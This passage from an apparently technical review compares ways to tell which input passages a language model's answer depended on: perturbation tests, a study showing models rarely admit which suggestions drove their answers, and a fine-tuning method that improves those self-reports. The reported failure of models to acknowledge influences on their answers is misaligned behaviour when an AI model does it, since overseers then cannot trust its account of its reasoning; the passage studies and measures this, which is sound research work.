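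Although the method has only one weight per segment, the paper argues that it captures interactions implicitly through its precision matrix, which records how certain the weights are. But the algorithm updates this matrix using only the masks it has run, not the values they produced, so the matrix counts how often the method kept two segments together. The values affect the matrix only by influencing the choice of later masks. The same sequence of masks would produce the same matrix even if the segments did not interact.

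The evidence for the claim is one HotpotQA question with 11 segments. After 200 rounds, the strongest correlations between weights were among segments on the same topic, at 0.18 for one such pair. Running the four-run test on every pair of the 11 segments would take 67 runs and measure the interactions directly.

### Training models to report what they used

Asking the model which passages its answer depended on would take even less computation, but Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found in *Did the Model Use That?* that eleven leading models are poor at reporting this. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential information, was at most 0.66 for user suggestions, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged only 10% of the suggestions that had determined its answer.

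CREDIT, introduced in October 2026, is a training method that improves a model's reports of which information influenced its answer. For each piece of information, the model answers the question four more times without it. If the original answer matched the piece and at most one of the new answers does, the piece counts as influential. If at least three of the new answers match, or the original did not, it counts as non-influential. CREDIT then fine-tunes the model on its own responses, changing only a final line that names the influential information or reads "none". Across four open models, this raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, and the trained model needs no extra runs when it answers.

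The labels come from removing one piece at a time, so they miss redundant passages, as leave-one-out scores do. If two passages state the same answer, the model can still give it when either one is removed. Both passages count as non-influential, and the correct report under this definition is "none", even if the model could not have answered with both removed. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information only when the pieces supported different answers, so their results don't cover this case.

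Chains don't fit the definition well either, because it requires each piece to point to an answer of its own. In the film example, A names the director but not the birthplace. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that pieces that matter only jointly would require extra answers for their combinations. The four-run test could produce such labels for pairs to use in training, but the computation needed would grow with the number of pairs.

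Asking an untrained model whether two inputs are interchangeable is unreliable. In experiments by Javadov and colleagues, the models' answers implied that either version of the network problem would be enough in 88.3% of cases, but running each version alone showed that this was true in 54.6%. For the film genres, the answers implied that both inputs were needed in 14.3% of cases, when the true figure was 38%. Rerunning the model is more reliable where the passages are easy to remove. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single rerun without a piece of information reproduces their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this estimate is optimistic because that run was one of the four.
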